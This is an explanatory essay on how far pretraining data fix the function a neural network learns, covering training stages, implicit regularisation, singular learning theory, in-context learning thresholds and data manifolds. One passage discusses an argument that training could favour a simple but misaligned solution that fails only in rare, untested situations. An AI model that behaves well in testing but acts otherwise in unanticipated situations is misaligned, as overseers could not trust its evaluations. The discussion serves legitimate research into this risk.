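# Whether Pretraining Data Fixes the Function a Deep Network Learns, and Whether It Can Be Changed Later

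## What a network learns and what it would mean for data to fix it

A deep neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a body of example data. The networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained in several rounds. The first is long and uses a vast and varied collection of text. Shorter rounds on selected material then turn this general text predictor into an assistant.

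Researchers disagree about how much pretraining settles. Some think pretraining data determine what the finished network can do, and that later training mostly affects presentation. Others think later training can add new abilities, beliefs and habits, or remove existing ones. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because people use "fixed" to mean at least four different things.

### The network as a function

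A network computes f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the weights. When θ is fixed, f maps inputs to outputs, and this mapping is the learned function.

In a language model, the input is a context, meaning the text so far, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) writes this function as f_θ : V*_K → Δ(V), where V is the vocabulary, V*_K the set of strings up to K tokens long, and Δ(V) the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the context "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. Their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, such as a chatbot's answer, software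 repeatedly picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the same function again.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For next-token prediction the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which at each position comes down to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that really came next. If the text goes on with "all", the prediction above costs −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the cost is about 2.53. The training software averages this over many positions and then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average:

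θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

This is gradient descent, where L is the average loss, ∇L is its gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and η is a small step size. In practice engineers use refinements of it such as AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) names AdamW as the default for pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment.

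This procedure pushes the model's probabilities towards how often each word follows a given context in the training text. Suppose that "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" nine times in ten and by "the" once in ten. The toy model's average loss on that context is then 0.85. A model that assigns exactly 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.33, the lowest possible. In general, the average loss equals the unpredictability of the text plus a penalty for the gap between the model's distribution and the true one. The penalty is zero only when the two match. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) therefore describe pretraining as density estimation, which means approximating a probability distribution from samples. They add that a perfect match would take prohibitively large amounts of data.

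The data define a target, and any sufficiently flexible network that gets close to the lowest possible loss must get close to that target. This is guaranteed only for contexts in the data, since many functions agree on all of those and differ elsewhere.

### The stages of training

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) treats language-model training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and loss. The first phase, pretraining, starts from random weights and uses a broad mix of web pages, books, academic papers and code. Each later phase starts from the weights the previous one produced.

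Midtraining follows pretraining and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data. Liu and colleagues note that the term has no standard definition. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Developers use midtraining to strengthen areas such as mathematics and code, to teach the model to handle longer documents, and to prepare it for later training. Pretraining and midtraining together produce a base model, which continues text and has no settled role as an assistant.

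Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to instructions paired with good responses. Preference training then shows the model two continuations of a context, one that people (or another model) accepted and one they rejected, and makes the accepted one more probable. Reinforcement learning changes the objective more thoroughly. The model writes its own answers, so the training examples now come partly from the function being trained. A checker or a scoring model gives each answer a reward r, and training raises the expected reward instead of lowering the error on a given text.

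Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient real example because its developers published the data and the intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to let the model handle longer texts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens, well under one per cent of the total. The imbalance is smaller in days. The 32-billion-weight version took about 47 days to reach a finished base model and about nine days of post-training, partly because the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. Neither ratio measures how much the learned function changed, because a few thousand examples can change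 every answer a model gives, while a trillion more tokens of ordinary web text might change very few.

The stages also overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the midtraining mix, so the Olmo 3 base model was trained on assistant-like text before any training as an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe one common kind of fine-tuning as continued next-token training, as though the new data sat at the end of the pretraining corpus. When the loss is the same, "pretraining" and "a later change" differ in the choice of data, its amount and its place in the order, and whether the order matters is an empirical question.

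### Betker's claim

In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, James Betker (2023) gave a short, much-quoted statement of the view that data decide everything. After almost a year training generative models at OpenAI, he reported that pretty much every model trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point" given enough weights and training time, even when their training configurations differed. His examples were mostly about images. Large image generators built on convolutions, which process an image through small local filters, produced the same pictures as generators built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Generating an image piece by piece gave the same results as diffusion, which starts from noise and cleans it up.

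Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else." On this view, the architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) affect only how efficiently the model uses computing power to approximate the data, and names like "ChatGPT" and "Claude" really refer to datasets.

That claim is too strong if read literally. A language model that cannot pass information between tokens will not match a transformer, however long it trains. Betker later accepted this kind of objection and narrowed the claim to networks that share the same basic components, are large enough, and train for long enough on the same data. He used "behaviour" to mean the typical response, the average over samples from the model.

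Betker also offered a thought experiment with two pairs of models. The first pair is a transformer and a Mamba model (a different design, which carries a running summary of the text forward), both trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of English text. The second pair is two transformers, one trained on the Pile and the other on Reddit comments. All four stop training at the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Betker bet that the first pair would give nearly identical average responses and that the second pair would differ a good deal.

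The narrowed claim is much more plausible and follows fairly naturally from the lowest-loss calculation, but it covers less. Stopping the models at equal MMLU scores excludes one of the main differences that architecture could make, which is how much a network learns from the same text. An average response also leaves out rare responses, which may be the ones that matter for safety or for hard problems.

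The word "dataset" could mean the pretraining corpus alone or the data from every stage of training. If it means the pretraining corpus, the claim implies that post-training barely matters, which would be a strange claim about ChatGPT. If it means all the data, post-training could still change a great deal, because new data would produce new behaviour. Betker's post does not specify which meaning is intended, and what the claim implies about later change depends almost entirely on this.

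### Four things that "fixed" can mean

In the plainest sense, data fixes what a network learns if networks trained separately on that data give the same outputs on inputs like it. For example, two models trained separately on the same web text might both continue "So long and thanks for all the" with "fish". Betker's narrowed claim is about this kind of agreement, and the training loss is directly relevant to it.

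The same two models might still give different answers to a sum with far more digits than any in their training text. Engineers call such unfamiliar inputs out of distribution. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) draws a related distinction between weight changes that preserve a network's output on all possible data and those that preserve it only on some subset. If data fixed the function in the full sense, models that agreed on familiar inputs would also have to agree on all others.

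People who say that pretraining fixes what a model can do often mean the abilities that a prompt or a little further training can bring out. A base model that answers a request for a translation with a list of similar requests might translate well once its prompt contains three worked examples, because it already had the ability despite its poor default behaviour. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a claim of this kind. It states that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities, and that post-training mainly selects a style for showing them. This can be true even if post-training has changed the model's everyday outputs almost beyond recognition.

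Durability is whether a change lasts after it has succeeded. A model fine-tuned to refuse questions about picking locks might start answering them again after a company trains it further on ordinary customer-service transcripts. Liu and colleagues measure forgetting as the loss on the pretraining data after post-training minus the loss on the same data before it. The same subtraction, applied to the data of the intended change before and after a later phase of training, shows how much of that change the later phase has undone. A pretrained function that is easy to alter could still be fixed in this sense if it tended to come back.

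Data can fix a network's function in one of these senses without fixing it in the others. It could almost completely determine the outputs on familiar inputs and leave those on unfamiliar inputs open. An ability could be missing from everything a user sees, yet a short prompt could still bring it out. To interpret a finding that a model did or did not change, readers therefore need to know which inputs the researchers tried, how hard they tried to bring the old behaviour back, and whether the model was trained further afterwards.

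### Weights, behaviour and internal features

A similar confusion arises over what changes. Experiments on later change may measure the weights, the outputs, or the internal activations between input and output (the network's representation of the input, or loosely its features). Any of these can change while another stays the same.

Prompting changes a model's behaviour but not its weights. Jurafsky and Martin note that only the context and the network's activations change. Strictly, the learned function stays the same too, because the user is evaluating the same f at a different x. For example, a company can give a model a new manner by putting hidden instructions in front of every conversation.

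Weights can also change without affecting behaviour. A rectified linear unit, a common type of hidden unit, passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If its incoming weight is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, an input of 5 gives an activation of 10 and an output of 30. Multiplying the incoming weight by ten and dividing the outgoing weight by ten raises the activation to 100, but the output is still 30, and it stays the same for every other input too. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged. Zhao and colleagues catalogue many such symmetries, including some in the attention layers of transformers. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to how differently two networks behave.

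The same example shows that features can change without changing behaviour, since the activation went from 10 to 100 and the output stayed the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out exactly for the simplest layered network, y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ turns the input into hidden activations h = W₁x and W₂ turns those into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from h to Qh, but the output is identical for every x because the two Qs cancel. Conversely, changing only W₂ can change the function the network computes while leaving its internal features the same.

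Practical networks are nonlinear, but the separation still holds. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving weight changes acts on the features in only three basic ways: adding, duplicating and rescaling them. For example, a network can have an extra hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero. The unit responds to inputs like any other, and a researcher recording activations would see it, but it contributes nothing to the output.

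Suppose that fine-tuning stops a model from giving some piece of information on ordinary prompts, but a probe of its activations still finds that information. The probe result is a reason to suspect that a different prompt, or a little more training, would bring the information back. It doesn't prove this, because a network can contain a feature that cannot affect its output. Testing the suspicion requires trying other prompts and training the model further.

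## Why the training data alone does not pick out one function

For any finite set of examples, many functions fit perfectly but disagree on unseen inputs, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The function a neural network learns therefore also depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture and training procedure to arrive at some functions rather than others that fit equally well.

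### One example and two answers

Suppose a model predicts a number from two inputs using y = b1·x1 + b2·x2, and the training set has a single example, with input (1, 2) and output 2. The model fits this example perfectly when b1 + 2·b2 = 2. The pairs (b1, b2) = (0, 1), (2, 0) and (−10, 6) all satisfy this equation, as does every other point on the line it defines.

One common way to choose among the solutions is to take the one with the smallest squared norm, b1² + b2². This is the point on the line closest to the origin, (0.4, 0.8). Another is to take the one with the smallest absolute norm, |b1| + |b2|. Since a unit of b2 adds twice as much to the output as a unit of b1, this solution uses b2 alone, which gives (0, 1). Both models have zero training error, but on the new input (1, 0) the first outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0.

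Both models would still fit perfectly, and still give different outputs for (1, 0), after a billion more examples whose inputs are all multiples of (1, 2). A single example whose input points in a different direction would be enough to distinguish them.

### What makes the choice

Nobody has to write the tie-breaking rule into the loss. Gradient descent can supply one by itself, an effect called implicit regularisation. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out exactly for a small model. They wrote each coefficient as a difference of two squares, b_i = u_i² − v_i², and started every u and v at the same value α. The model can still represent every linear function, and it starts at b = 0 whatever α is. They proved that if gradient descent with very small steps reaches zero error, it reaches the fit that minimises

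Q_α(b) = α² Σ q(b_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

When α is large, Q_α behaves like the squared norm, and when α is small it behaves like the absolute norm. For the one-example problem above, the formula gives these results:

| Starting value α | Learned (b1, b2) | Answer on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.400, 0.800) | 0.400 |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.097 |
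| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.010 |

The data, the available functions and the final training error are the same in every row. The starting value matters because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight itself. Weights that start tiny grow roughly exponentially, so the coefficient with the stronger input pulls far ahead. Weights that start large hardly change in relative terms, and the model behaves like ordinary linear regression. Researchers call these the rich and lazy regimes. (Starting weights matter in fine-tuning too, where they come from pretraining.)

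Which bias is better depends on the problem. Woodworth and colleagues show that when only r of d coefficients are non-zero, the small initialisation needs on the order of r·log d examples to generalise well, while the large one needs on the order of d. The small initialisation has this advantage because the problem is sparse, and would not have it if every input mattered a little.

The mapping from weights to functions is a source of bias, as is gradient descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that a probability distribution over weights induces a very uneven distribution over functions, because some functions correspond to a much larger volume of weight settings than others. Solutions that tolerate small changes to their weights ("flat" solutions) fill more of the weight space. They also tend to be simpler, in the sense of being more compressible,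 because their weights can be stored less precisely. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weight vectors at random until one fit the training data. Networks found this way generalised competitively with networks trained by gradient descent, so at least part of the preference for functions that generalise must come from how weights map to functions.

### Loss against complexity

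Singular learning theory, developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe, describes this preference more precisely. The mathematician Daniel Murfet explains the theory's measure of complexity with sums of squares in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Suppose a model has ten weights. Near one solution, the loss rises like a sum of ten squares, so any change to the weights makes the fit worse. Near another, it rises like a sum of eight squares, so the weights can move in two directions without raising the loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, is half the number of squares, which gives 5 for the first solution and 4 for the second. It works as a count of effective parameters, and a lower value means a simpler solution.

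The theory concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every weight setting and updates it as samples arrive. For a region of weights around a solution with average loss L, after n samples, the negative logarithm of the region's share of the probability is approximately

n·L + λ·log n

plus smaller terms and a constant common to all regions. The region with the lowest total is the most probable.

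Suppose the simple solution has L = 0.51 and λ = 4, and the complex one has L = 0.50 and λ = 5. After 100 samples the totals are about 69.4 and 73.0, which favours the simple solution by about 37 to 1, even though it fits worse. After 1,000 samples the totals are about 537.6 and 534.5, which favours the complex solution by about 22 to 1. The preference switches at about 650 samples. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with the logarithm of n, so enough data always favours the better fit.

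However, engineers train networks by gradient descent, and no theorem extends the result to that case. Murfet calls this extension theoretically unjustified so far, and said it was still unclear how relevant the predicted switches are to very large models. For real networks, the formula is most useful for suggesting hypotheses.

### What the random-label experiment refuted

An older explanation of generalisation relied on limits to what a model could fit. If a class of functions is too restricted to match arbitrary labels, a good fit to real labels is unlikely to be luck. In classical statistical learning theory, capacity measures how flexible a class is, and the guarantees of generalisation weaken as capacity grows.

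In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained deep networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, replacing more and more of the labels with random ones until all were random. With unchanged training settings, the networks still fitted the training labels perfectly, even when every label was random. Error on new images rose towards 90 per cent, the rate for guessing among ten classes, as the labels became fully random.

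This result refuted the idea that these networks generalise because they are unable to fit noise. It also showed that the capacity of the function class alone cannot explain their success, since that capacity is the same for true and random labels. It did not refute every theory of generalisation. Wilson argues that older bounds which depend on the particular function learned easily account for the result. Wilson also reproduces much the same behaviour using a 150th-order polynomial with heavier penalties on higher powers, which fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference among functions that excludes none of them.

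The experiment also shows how much the training data affects what a network learns, since the same architecture and settings produced a useful classifier from one set of labels and a useless one from another.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

The kind of bound Wilson favours starts with a single function h, chosen before seeing the data. If its loss on each sample lies between 0 and 1 and the n samples are independent, the chance that its average loss on them is more than ε below its expected loss is at most exp(−2nε²). But training picks h after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every function training might have picked.

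The solution is to assign each function a weight P(h) in advance, with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and to allow each function a failure chance of δ·P(h). The total chance of failure is then at most δ. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ·P(h) and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

One natural choice gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. If h compresses to C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. For a trained model that compresses to one million bits (125 kilobytes), with a billion independent samples and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 693,000. Dividing by two billion and taking the square root gives 0.019, so expected loss is at most 0.019 above training loss, however many weights the uncompressed network had. Seven billion weights stored at four bits each take 28 billion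 bits, and with the same number of samples the bound on the gap is about 3.1, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Bounds on real networks can still be informative. Wilson cites one by Lotfi and colleagues that limits a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of weights to 16.6 per cent error, with at least 95 per cent confidence.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to how researchers use the word "simplicity" here. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of functions to generalisation. Newer accounts rely on properties of individual models, such as a small norm or a short description, and in their view no theorem connects these properties to generalisation in the same way. Wilson's bound partly answers this objection, because it relates the description length of one trained model to its generalisation gap. But the bound holds for any weights P(h) fixed in advance,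 including those from a code that gives short descriptions to convoluted functions. Whether a function with a short description in an ordinary code can fit real data well is an empirical question that the theorem does not settle.

The bound also does not limit the loss on unfamiliar inputs, because "expected loss" means the average over the distribution that produced the training samples. Suppose one kind of input makes up a millionth of that distribution. Getting every such input wrong would raise a model's expected loss by at most 0.000001, which is negligible next to a gap of 0.019. But if users sent the model only inputs of that kind, its loss would be 1. Even an infinite sample would guarantee nothing about inputs that never occur in training, like (1, 0) in the earlier example.

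### How the variety of tasks can select the algorithm

Training data can still strongly influence what a network does away from the training examples. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) report a well-controlled experiment in which changing how varied the training data were led the network to learn a different algorithm.

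They trained transformers on in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Each task was a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The prompt contained up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y was w·x plus noise, and the model had to predict each y from the pairs before it. They drew M vectors at random and used only those M tasks throughout pretraining.

A model could solve this in two ways. It could memorise the M vectors and average them with weights proportional to exp(−squared error/2σ²), where the squared error is each vector's error on the examples in the prompt and σ² is the noise variance. Or it could estimate w directly from the prompt by ridge regression, ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y hold the examples. Memorising gives the lowest possible pretraining loss for any finite M, but fails on new tasks when M is small. Ridge regression works about equally well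 on old and new tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising method. With more tasks, they behaved increasingly like ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks moved the model towards memorising if the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it moved the model towards ridge regression, even though a solution with lower training loss existed.

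So the variety of the data, acting through an inductive bias, changed what the network did on tasks it had never seen. If the pretraining loss alone had determined the result, every model would have memorised. The threshold also depended on the network and its training. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it. A smaller transformer's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that transformer deeper or wider raised it.

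The test tasks were new only in a limited sense, because their vectors came from the same Gaussian distribution as the training vectors. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, therefore left out part of the task space. Their tasks were directions in ten dimensions, and they trained models only on directions within a chosen angle of a fixed pole. When that angle was no more than about 120°, models did well mainly inside the training region. At larger angles, they solved tasks in every direction, including those nearly opposite the pole. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°.

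The result is less dramatic than the angles make it seem, because in ten dimensions a cap reaching 120° from the pole covers about 94 per cent of the sphere, and one reaching 135° covers over 99 per cent. Still, the missing directions were up to 60° from anything in training, and a Bayesian predictor that assumed only directions in the training region were possible could never have predicted one of them.

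### Why the switch happens

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, repeated the regression experiment with a two-layer transformer and compared the results with singular learning theory. Their models memorised the tasks when there were up to 128, and ended near ridge regression with 362 or more. In the upper part of the memorising range, models first approached ridge regression and later left it to specialise. This fits the trade-off between loss and complexity, in which a more complex, more accurate solution replaces a simpler, less accurate one. The estimated λ of the trained models rose with the number of memorised tasks until it passed the value for ridge regression. The Bayesian formula implies that memorising should always be favoured eventually, but above the threshold models never switched to it during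 training, and the paper leaves the reason open.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a similar trade-off to predict a transformer's outputs. They modelled the outputs as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising methods' predictions, with weights that depend on each method's loss and complexity. With three fitted parameters and no access to the network's weights, this average matched the transformer's outputs almost perfectly throughout training, in regression and two other kinds of task.

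Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside the networks and found that two different thresholds were involved. Their data were sequences from K random processes, each with its own probabilities of moving from one of ten symbols to the next. One circuit looked up what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any process. The other identified which of the K processes was generating the sequence and used the stored probabilities for that process.

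The first threshold, at about 94 processes, came from competition between two circuits. The one that began to predict well first received more of the later training signal, and the other stalled. When the team slowed the learning of the generalising circuit without changing the architecture or the data, the threshold roughly doubled. The second threshold, which they estimated by extrapolation at about 7,000, seems to reflect capacity. Above it, the network apparently cannot store enough processes for memorising to be worthwhile. Between the two thresholds, models generalised at first and memorised later.

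Gibson and colleagues trained 64 copies of a network on the same task distribution with 94 processes, varying only the random seed. Some copies developed the generalising circuit early, and others had not developed it by the end of training. The number of processes reliably predicts which algorithm a network learns except near the threshold, where the result depends on chance in the training run.

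### "You Are What You Eat"

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use this kind of evidence in *You Are What You Eat* to argue that AI safety requires a scientific understanding of every step from training data to behaviour. Patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves on new inputs. Two networks can do equally well in training while computing their answers differently, so good test results do not show that they will behave alike elsewhere. Most methods for making AI systems do what people want work by changing the training data, so they control the internal structure only indirectly.

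The toy experiments support the first steps well. Changing only the number of tasks changed the circuit, and near a threshold the same data produced different circuits that handled new inputs differently. Nobody knows how well this carries over to language models, partly because researchers have no good way to count the "tasks" in web text.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula n·L + λ·log n to make a more speculative argument that training might settle on a simple but misaligned solution even when the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. Their main example is the regression experiment, but the simple solution there was ridge regression, which handled new tasks better. The example supports the claim that training can favour a simpler solution, but it doesn't show that this tends to do harm.

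The formula also limits how much less accurate the shortcut can be than the intended solution while remaining more probable. Suppose the intended solution needs a million more effective parameters than the shortcut, and that ten trillion training tokens are independent samples, which they are not. The shortcut then remains more probable only if its average loss per token is higher by less than about 0.000003. A shortcut that often gave wrong answers would exceed that limit, but one that failed only in very rare situations could stay within it, and a safety failure might go unnoticed in such situations.

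The conclusion that understanding is necessary seems too strong as a general rule. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error may be enough, and reply that steam engines needed a theory of heat once engineers pushed them to extreme pressures. In the regression experiments, though, researchers could tell memorising from ridge regression by giving the network new tasks and comparing its answers, without examining its internal structure. That approach works when testers know which unfamiliar inputs matter and can produce them. The case for studying internal structure is strongest for situations that testers cannot anticipate or safely stage.

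## How the shape of the data constrains the function

Real data fill very little of the space of possible inputs, so unfamiliar inputs are easy to find. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and a list drawn at random almost always looks like static. The manifold hypothesis, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) state it in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, is that many datasets of images and text lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the data have coordinates.

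A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat close up. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to specify a position on it. For example, photographs of a chair on a turntable, with the lighting and camera fixed, form a loop in pixel space. The loop has an intrinsic dimension of one because the chair's angle determines every pixel.

### A function on a circle

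Suppose that every training input lies on the unit circle, x² + y² = 1, and that the correct output is y. The function g(x, y) = y fits perfectly. So does

g_c(x, y) = y + c(x² + y² − 1)

for every value of c, because the bracket is zero on the circle. At (2, 0), however, g gives 0 and g_c gives 3c.

Training on points from the unit circle cannot determine c. The derivative of the output with respect to c is x² + y² − 1, which is zero at every training point, so gradient descent leaves c at its initial value. A single later example off the circle can determine c without changing any output on the circle. For example, a target of 6 at (2, 0) requires c = 2.

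The freedom depends on the model as well as the data. Data on the circle would force a model that could only compute ax + by to learn a = 0 and b = 1, which would fix its answers everywhere. Deep networks are flexible enough to include many terms like the one in brackets.

Real data lie near a manifold more often than exactly on it. At a distance of 1.01 from the centre, the bracket is about 0.02, so inputs there influence c only weakly. Under squared error, one example at (2, 0) has as much weight in setting c as about 22,000 examples at 1.01. A small amount of unusual data can therefore have more effect than a large amount of ordinary data on what a model does far from the ordinary data.

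### Measuring the dimension

Nobody can see the manifold of natural photographs, so researchers estimate its dimension from distances between data points. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of points within a short distance r of a given point grows like r^d. One method, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, give the share of points whose ratio is below μ as 1 − μ^(−d). Setting this share to one half gives

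d = ln 2 / ln(median ratio).

A median ratio of 1.41 indicates about two dimensions, 1.035 about 20, and 1.0175 about 40, so high estimates depend on tiny differences in distance. Sharma and Kaplan found the method fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually too low beyond that.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a related estimator that averages such ratios over the k nearest neighbours. They tried values of k from 3 to 20:

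| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 |

In a test on generated images where only ten of the generator's input numbers varied, the estimator gave intrinsic dimensions of around ten. Classifiers trained to distinguish generated images of two dog breeds needed more examples when the images' intrinsic dimension was raised from 16 to 128. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the intrinsic dimension held constant, made little difference to the number of examples needed.

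The same methods also give low estimates of dimension inside networks. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimated 16 dimensions for a face-recognition network that represents each face with 512 numbers. *Intrinsic Dimension of Data Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) found that the estimate rises over the early layers of image classifiers and falls over the later ones. It also found that the estimate for the last hidden layer predicts accuracy on new images. Neither pattern appeared in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels.

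The rise in estimated intrinsic dimension can't be a real increase. Schulte and Rügamer note that almost all network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor, and prove that such a map cannot raise the intrinsic dimension. In their experiments, the estimates closely followed how evenly the activations spread over different directions. The link with accuracy may well be real, but it is probably with this spread rather than with intrinsic dimension.

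### How layers separate classes

A classifier's last layer can only divide its inputs with a flat boundary, so the earlier layers have to transform the data until a flat boundary can separate the classes. Suppose one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and another on a circle of radius 2 around the same centre. No straight line separates them. Four rectified linear units can compute the positive parts of x, −x, y and −y, which add up to |x| + |y|. This sum is between 1 and 1.41 on the inner circle and between 2 and 2.83 on the outer one, so a threshold of 1.7 classifies every point correctly.

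A threshold of 1.5 would too. The two classifiers agree on all the data but disagree about (1.6, 0), which lies in the gap between the circles. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that image datasets have such gaps, with different classes on disconnected manifolds. The data then determine which side of the boundary each class is on, but the boundary's exact position depends on inductive bias or on later examples from the gap.

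### Dimension and scale

Sharma and Kaplan also used intrinsic dimension to explain why larger networks have lower loss. They imagined a network dividing the manifold into N small cells, with N proportional to the number of weights, and fitting a flat piece in each. In d dimensions the width of a cell, s, is proportional to N^(−1/d). A flat piece misses a smooth function by an amount proportional to s². Squared error grows with the square of the miss, as does the part of the cross-entropy that training can remove, so

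loss ∝ N^(−4/d).

Halving the loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many weights, which is twice as many when d is 4 and 32 times as many when d is 20.

Controlled tests supported the prediction. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the dimension implied by the loss curve closely matched the one they measured from activations. When the target was the sum of a three-input function and a six-input function, the loss fell as if only the six-input part mattered, as the theory predicts. Results from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also fit the prediction.

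The theory fitted language models poorly. Setting their published exponent of 0.076 equal to 4/d implies about 53 dimensions, but activations from a small GPT-2 model gave at least 90. The theory allows this gap, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent. Later work has weakened the comparison further. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives an exponent of 2/d, which would make 0.076 imply about 26 dimensions. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also uses 2/d, and says that the 0.076 partly reflects large models trained on too little data. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) reports that on modular addition (clock arithmetic) the fitted exponent changed by about half between problem sizes, although the theory gives no reason for it to change.

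The argument is therefore at best a rough guide for language. Even where it works, it only concerns loss on the data manifold. A larger network fits the function more closely there, but the added size does not further constrain its output at a point off the manifold, such as (2, 0).

### Curved features in language models

Manifolds also appear inside language models, where they represent particular concepts. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the days of the year arranged in a circle. They assume that each value corresponds to one direction in the model's activations, and that close values have similar directions. If the cosine similarity of two directions is g(D²) for values a short distance D apart, the directions are about √(−2g′(0))·D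 apart. Adding up these short steps gives lengths along the curve in the model that are proportional to distances in the concept.

GPT-2 small represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve, in almost perfect order but unevenly spaced. The spacing fits a logarithmic scale of years before 2019, when the model was released, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, 1990 and 1999 are nearly five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909.

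*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such shapes to the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how many months apart they are. The paper proves that, in simple models that learn one vector per word from these counts, this symmetry makes the months' vectors vary as sines and cosines of the time of year, which puts the months on a loop. The predicted shapes also match the internal representations of large language models.

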